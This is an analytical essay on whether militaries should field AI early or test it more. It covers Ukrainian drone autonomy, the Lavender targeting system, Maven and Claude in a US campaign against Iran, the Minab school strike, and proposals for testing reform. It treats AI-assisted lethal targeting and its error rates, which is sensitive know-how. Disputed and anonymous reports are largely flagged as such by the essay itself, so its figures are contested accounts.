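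In a country under bombardment, it is hard to deny that delay leads to deaths, but whether it leads to more deaths than it prevents depends on the system. Suppose a new drone would save two soldiers a month, and another month of testing has a one in twenty chance of finding a fault that would kill 30 people. Waiting would lose two lives and save an average of one and a half, so the army should field the drone. If the chance is one in ten, waiting would save an average of three lives, so the army should keep testing. The people at risk may also differ, since delay mostly endangers a force's own soldiers while a targeting fault may kill civilians. A government can reduce the deaths caused by delay if it chooses when to open a campaign, but not if it is resisting an invasion.

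### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine comes closest to meeting all four premises. Its developers have mostly automated single functions instead of whole missions, and the first functions to spread were those that counter jamming. One locates the drone without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored images. Another takes over in the last stretch of flight and steers the drone into a target the pilot has picked on the screen, even if the radio link fails. Software that searches for targets by itself has been slower to prove dependable.

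This order resembles a set of increments, although many small companies arrived at it without a common plan. The first steps were also the ones where errors cost the least. When a drone gets lost or misses a truck, the army usually loses only that drone. Stanley told Congress that Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each.

Feedback travels quickly because pilots can send video and complaints straight to the makers, and some engineers visit the units. Makers often say they change software within days or weeks. Stanley gave no figures for this ability to find a battlefield problem and field a solution quickly, but considered it a more important lesson for the Pentagon than the low price. There is no public log of versions and results, so outsiders cannot tell how many changes helped, did nothing, or broke something that used to work.

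The most widely repeated hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It reported that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attack drones from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. The study relied heavily on interviews, and these figures do not come from a controlled trial. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, found that 60% to 80% of ordinary drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the pilots. The remaining 20% to 40% is higher than Bondar's rate for ordinary drones, which would make the gain from autonomy smaller.

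Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave a much lower figure for a harder task, telling Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He and Bondar may both be right, because steering towards a truck that a pilot has already found is easier than finding one under netting, as the laboratory and field results described earlier suggest.

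Even for one function, the success rate depends on which flights people count. Suppose crews launch 100 drones with guidance software. Forty crash, lose their link or find nothing before the pilot can select a target. Of the 60 that lock on, 45 hit. The software's maker can truthfully claim a success rate of 75%, but the brigade that paid for all 100 drones got 45%. Ukraine's government also gives units points for strikes they can prove on video, which they can spend on more drones. The scheme gives developers footage of many hits, but crews have less reason to submit footage of misses, from which developers would learn more.

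No one can attribute the whole improvement to AI. Both sides have also flown drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jammers cannot interrupt. Pilots gained experience over the same months, and Russian jamming varied from one sector to the next. An army could separate the guidance software's effect from these other factors by installing it on a randomly chosen half of the drones in a shipment and recording every launch. With several hundred flights a week on some parts of the front, the trial might produce an answer in less than a month.

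If Bondar's figures are roughly right, the military gain is large. At a 15% success rate, a crew needs nearly seven drones for each hit, and at 75% it needs between one and two. An army could accept many software faults in return for that saving. The evidence is therefore fairly good that early fielding suits a cheap drone whose pilot chooses the target, but it does little to show whether early fielding suits software that chooses targets.

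### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system helped choose targets, and the army reportedly measured its accuracy before relying on it. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian news outlet, published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about the system, which rated how likely a person in Gaza was to be a militant. The officers said that intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system for wide use.

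War on the Rocks summarises reports that the system then flagged about 37,000 people and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The officers told +972 that this was mostly enough time to confirm that the target was a man. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked.

The Israeli army disputed this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. No outside body has been able to inspect the system, so the accuracy figure and the denial both depend on people with inside knowledge.

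Taken at face value, the check was quick and reasonably large. With 270 correct answers out of 300, for example, the true accuracy for similar selections would probably be between about 86% and 93%. An army can therefore measure a system's accuracy even in the first weeks of a war. But the staff checked only whether each person was linked to Hamas, not whether he was a lawful target or where he was at the time, and they relied on the army's own intelligence, which could be wrong. One officer also said that the number of names depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. If commanders lowered that threshold after the check, the 90% figure did not measure the accuracy of the new list.

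If the officers' account is accurate, the army knew that Lavender had a 10% error rate and used it anyway. More testing would not have settled whether that rate was acceptable, which is the most serious question about the system, because testers can only report how often it wrongly marks people as targets.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

American forces used AI against Iran on a much larger scale than in any earlier trial. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials relied on the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.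 Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude resembled a chatbot more than a free-roaming agent and had no connection that would let it launch a weapon.

Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, about 340 a day. Their War on the Rocks article cites the Washington Post for the first figure and Breaking Defense, which reported Pentagon data, for the second. Other accounts describe both numbers as counts of targets struck. Neither number measures what the software alone contributed, because a proposed target may not be attacked and several strikes may hit one target.

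The pace does not show whether, or how carefully, anyone checked the targets. Half-hour reviews of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 42 people could complete in one twelve-hour shift. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war.

Stanley's statement of 14 May is the Pentagon's fullest public account. He credited Maven and a related data platform with enabling the strikes on more than 13,000 targets and compressing targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours, which may describe a different step. He reported that the number of users had grown fourfold and daily use of AI data eightfold, and that his teams had added new sources of intercepted signals and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. He concluded that the remaining question was how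 to extend such systems to three million users, "not whether it works".

All of these measure speed and use. Stanley did not say how many identifications were wrong, how many proposals officers rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong place. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has written that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. A classified record of Maven's errors may exist, but nothing in the statement to Congress indicates that one does.

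A high rate of strikes is also a poor measure of success in war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, found no conclusive victory almost nine months after the campaign began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the AI systems serve mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials also said that the AI largely performed as programmed, but a program can work as its designers intended and still present an outdated record as a valid target.

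The combat record is becoming less relevant because the model has changed. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude hours before the first strikes, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models, and Palantir's Maven work had moved months earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Maven's performance with Claude in the campaign is weak evidence of how it performs with a replacement, and no public comparison of the two models on the same cases exists.

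### What inquiries have established about the Minab strike

On the first day of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the results of its investigation. In October, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay its release until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. There has been no public sign of a release since.

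In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, at Minab and Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. The mission's finding concerns the legality of the strikes and does not depend on whether AI contributed to them.

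Everything else about the cause comes from mostly anonymous accounts of unpublished work. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the school had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian base. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* explains that the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

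Accounts of AI's role in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators considered over-reliance on AI one of several causes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relayed Bloomberg's report, said some staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

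*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), however, relays statements from CNN's sources that the targeting platform did contain alerts and that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The alerts and the misplaced expectations may have involved different software or different people, but outsiders cannot tell until the Pentagon publishes its report. None of the accounts establishes that an AI system decided to attack the school.

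If the leaked accounts are broadly right, a stale record propagated from a database to a target list and then to a missile's coordinates. Speed made it less likely that anyone would stop the error. Zee News reports that staff once spent hours preparing proposed target lists and that Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes. The specialists who assess the risk to civilians never reviewed the site.

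Palantir afterwards added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. Supporters of early fielding could cite this as a case where use exposed a weakness and developers quickly repaired it. But testers could have found the weakness without a war by putting 100 sites whose use was known to have changed into a copy of the database and counting how many the software and staff together caught.

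### Replies from testers and critics

Few critics of early fielding want a return to slow software. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), then the two most recent heads of the operational test office, wrote *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* a few months after Hegseth had cut the office's staff. They welcomed fast updates but feared that a flashy demonstration or a contractor's glowing report would create false confidence by hiding a flaw that only an independent test would expose. They imagined a mission that fails because one type of drone cannot connect through a particular network in a condition that nobody tested.

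Schmidt and Guertin also argued that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system whose limits they do not know. The Iran campaign fits this argument poorly, because Central Command used Maven at enormous scale without any published test of its current accuracy, although commanders may have seen classified results. Schmidt and Guertin also warned about over-trust, which looks like the more pressing danger once a war has begun. They gave no figures for how often independent tests had caught what others missed, and both had led the office whose value they were defending.

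The proposed remedy is close to staged development. Units would receive small updates, test them against AI-generated scenarios, and use prototypes alongside proven equipment, all in a "controlled and reversible way". That could work well for a drone's navigation software, because a unit can restore an earlier version overnight. But if an update leads to a mistaken strike, restoring the earlier version can't undo the harm, even if it prevents another such strike.

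Shanahan accepts the premise of fast adaptation and concludes that testing has to change. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the services used to upgrade software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several rounds of tests. With updates arriving in hours or days, he doubted that each could go back to a central test facility "in the heat of war". He suggested that units might have their own qualified AI testers, identified by a special patch. He also warned that racing China to field AI would put systems on the battlefield that do not work as intended.

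In an afternoon, a tester in the unit could run regression tests for the reconnaissance drone on 300 labelled pictures from the past month's fighting and refuse an update that failed them. He would probably not have the time or skill to invent new attacks. He would also answer to a commander who wanted the update, a conflict of interest that independent testing is meant to avoid.

Kane and Chaudhry criticize the target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release. They call much of the past 18 months' removal of barriers overdue, but they say the Pentagon did not build the means to judge what it then let in. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Kane is a fellow at a public-service institute that places technology experts in government.

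They cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and a model inside Maven can consult intelligence reports, so the range does not predict its error rate at a headquarters. The results do show how much reliability varies with the task. A month may be enough time to check a model on one task but far too little to check it on everything three million people might ask.

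The Pentagon's other procedures are too slow for the 30-day target. According to Kane and Chaudhry, certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, no respondent reported less than six months. Kane and Chaudhry propose making provisional security approvals the default for models that change often, but keeping a separate, independent test of whether the model does its job, because a secure model can still be wrong. They argue that the department now depends largely on vendors' own benchmarks. Congress also authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, but the department set up none of them by the deadlines.

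Some of this may change under NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. In the same paper, Horowitz doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it names no office to do the verifying and provides no money for it.

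The missed demonstrations give their argument some support. The department missed its July deadline for the seven priority projects and had not commented on their status when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August. Not all seven had stalled. In May, Stanley said that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, and that Swarm Forge was already in testing. But the projects were late even though the Barrier Removal Board could waive most department rules for them, which suggests that rules were not the only thing slowing them. A shortage of engineers, computing power or usable data would also cause delays, and waiving rules would not fix it.

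### What a combat record can measure

Neither the Ukrainian nor the Iranian record shows how often strikes go wrong. Ukraine has thousands of videos of successful strikes but no full count of launches. The Pentagon has counted its strikes in Iran but has not published how many were mistaken. If one strike in a thousand hit the wrong place, 13,000 strikes would include about 13 mistakes, and if one in a hundred did, they would include about 130. The published figures are consistent with either rate, but the two rates would justify very different decisions about the software.

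Kane and Chaudhry go further, claiming that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of Maven's identifications were correct, though they cannot know what classified files contain. The Pentagon could answer them cheaply by having independent analysts review 300 strikes chosen at random. If the analysts found no mistakes, the error rate would probably be below 1%, but there could still be as many as 130 mistakes across all the strikes. The review would also have to record what Maven proposed and what people changed, because a strike may be correct only because an officer caught a wrong proposal.

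Combat exposes some errors far more readily than others:

| | Guidance software on a cheap drone | Targeting software at a headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Misses the vehicle the pilot chose | Presents the wrong building as a target |
| Who notices | The pilot, usually within seconds | Perhaps nobody, unless outsiders investigate |
| Immediate cost | A drone worth about $1,000 | Possibly many lives |
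| A second attempt | May hit the vehicle | May repeat the error, if the same record is still in the database |

A pilot who watches a drone miss gives the developer a prompt and fairly reliable report, but a planner who approves the wrong building may see what looks like a successful strike. The system would then record its worst failures as hits, and the next model trained on that record would learn the same mistake. Minab came to light because families, reporters and weapons analysts examined the site, but a mistaken strike on an empty warehouse might never be counted.

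The seriousness of a possible error matters more than the price of the machine. If a $500 drone's software switches its target from an armoured vehicle to an ambulance in the last seconds of flight, the mistake is as serious as a wrong entry on a target list. Ukraine's experience supports giving such a drone better steering early, but not letting it pick its own target on the same timetable. Wallin, by contrast, worries that the Pentagon will get "bogged down in process" if it tests an AI tool for personnel records as though it were a weapon.

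Armed forces can also collect wartime data before they depend on a system. A headquarters could run new targeting software beside its existing staff for a month, giving it the same intelligence but keeping its proposals from anyone planning a strike. Analysts could then compare the software's proposed targets with the staff's and investigate each disagreement. This would test the software against real camouflage, stale records and a real enemy, and would require some computing power and the analysts' time. It would not show how much officers come to rely on the software once they can see its proposals. Testers would have to study that separately, in exercises that mix wrong proposals with right ones and give officers as little time as they would have in war.
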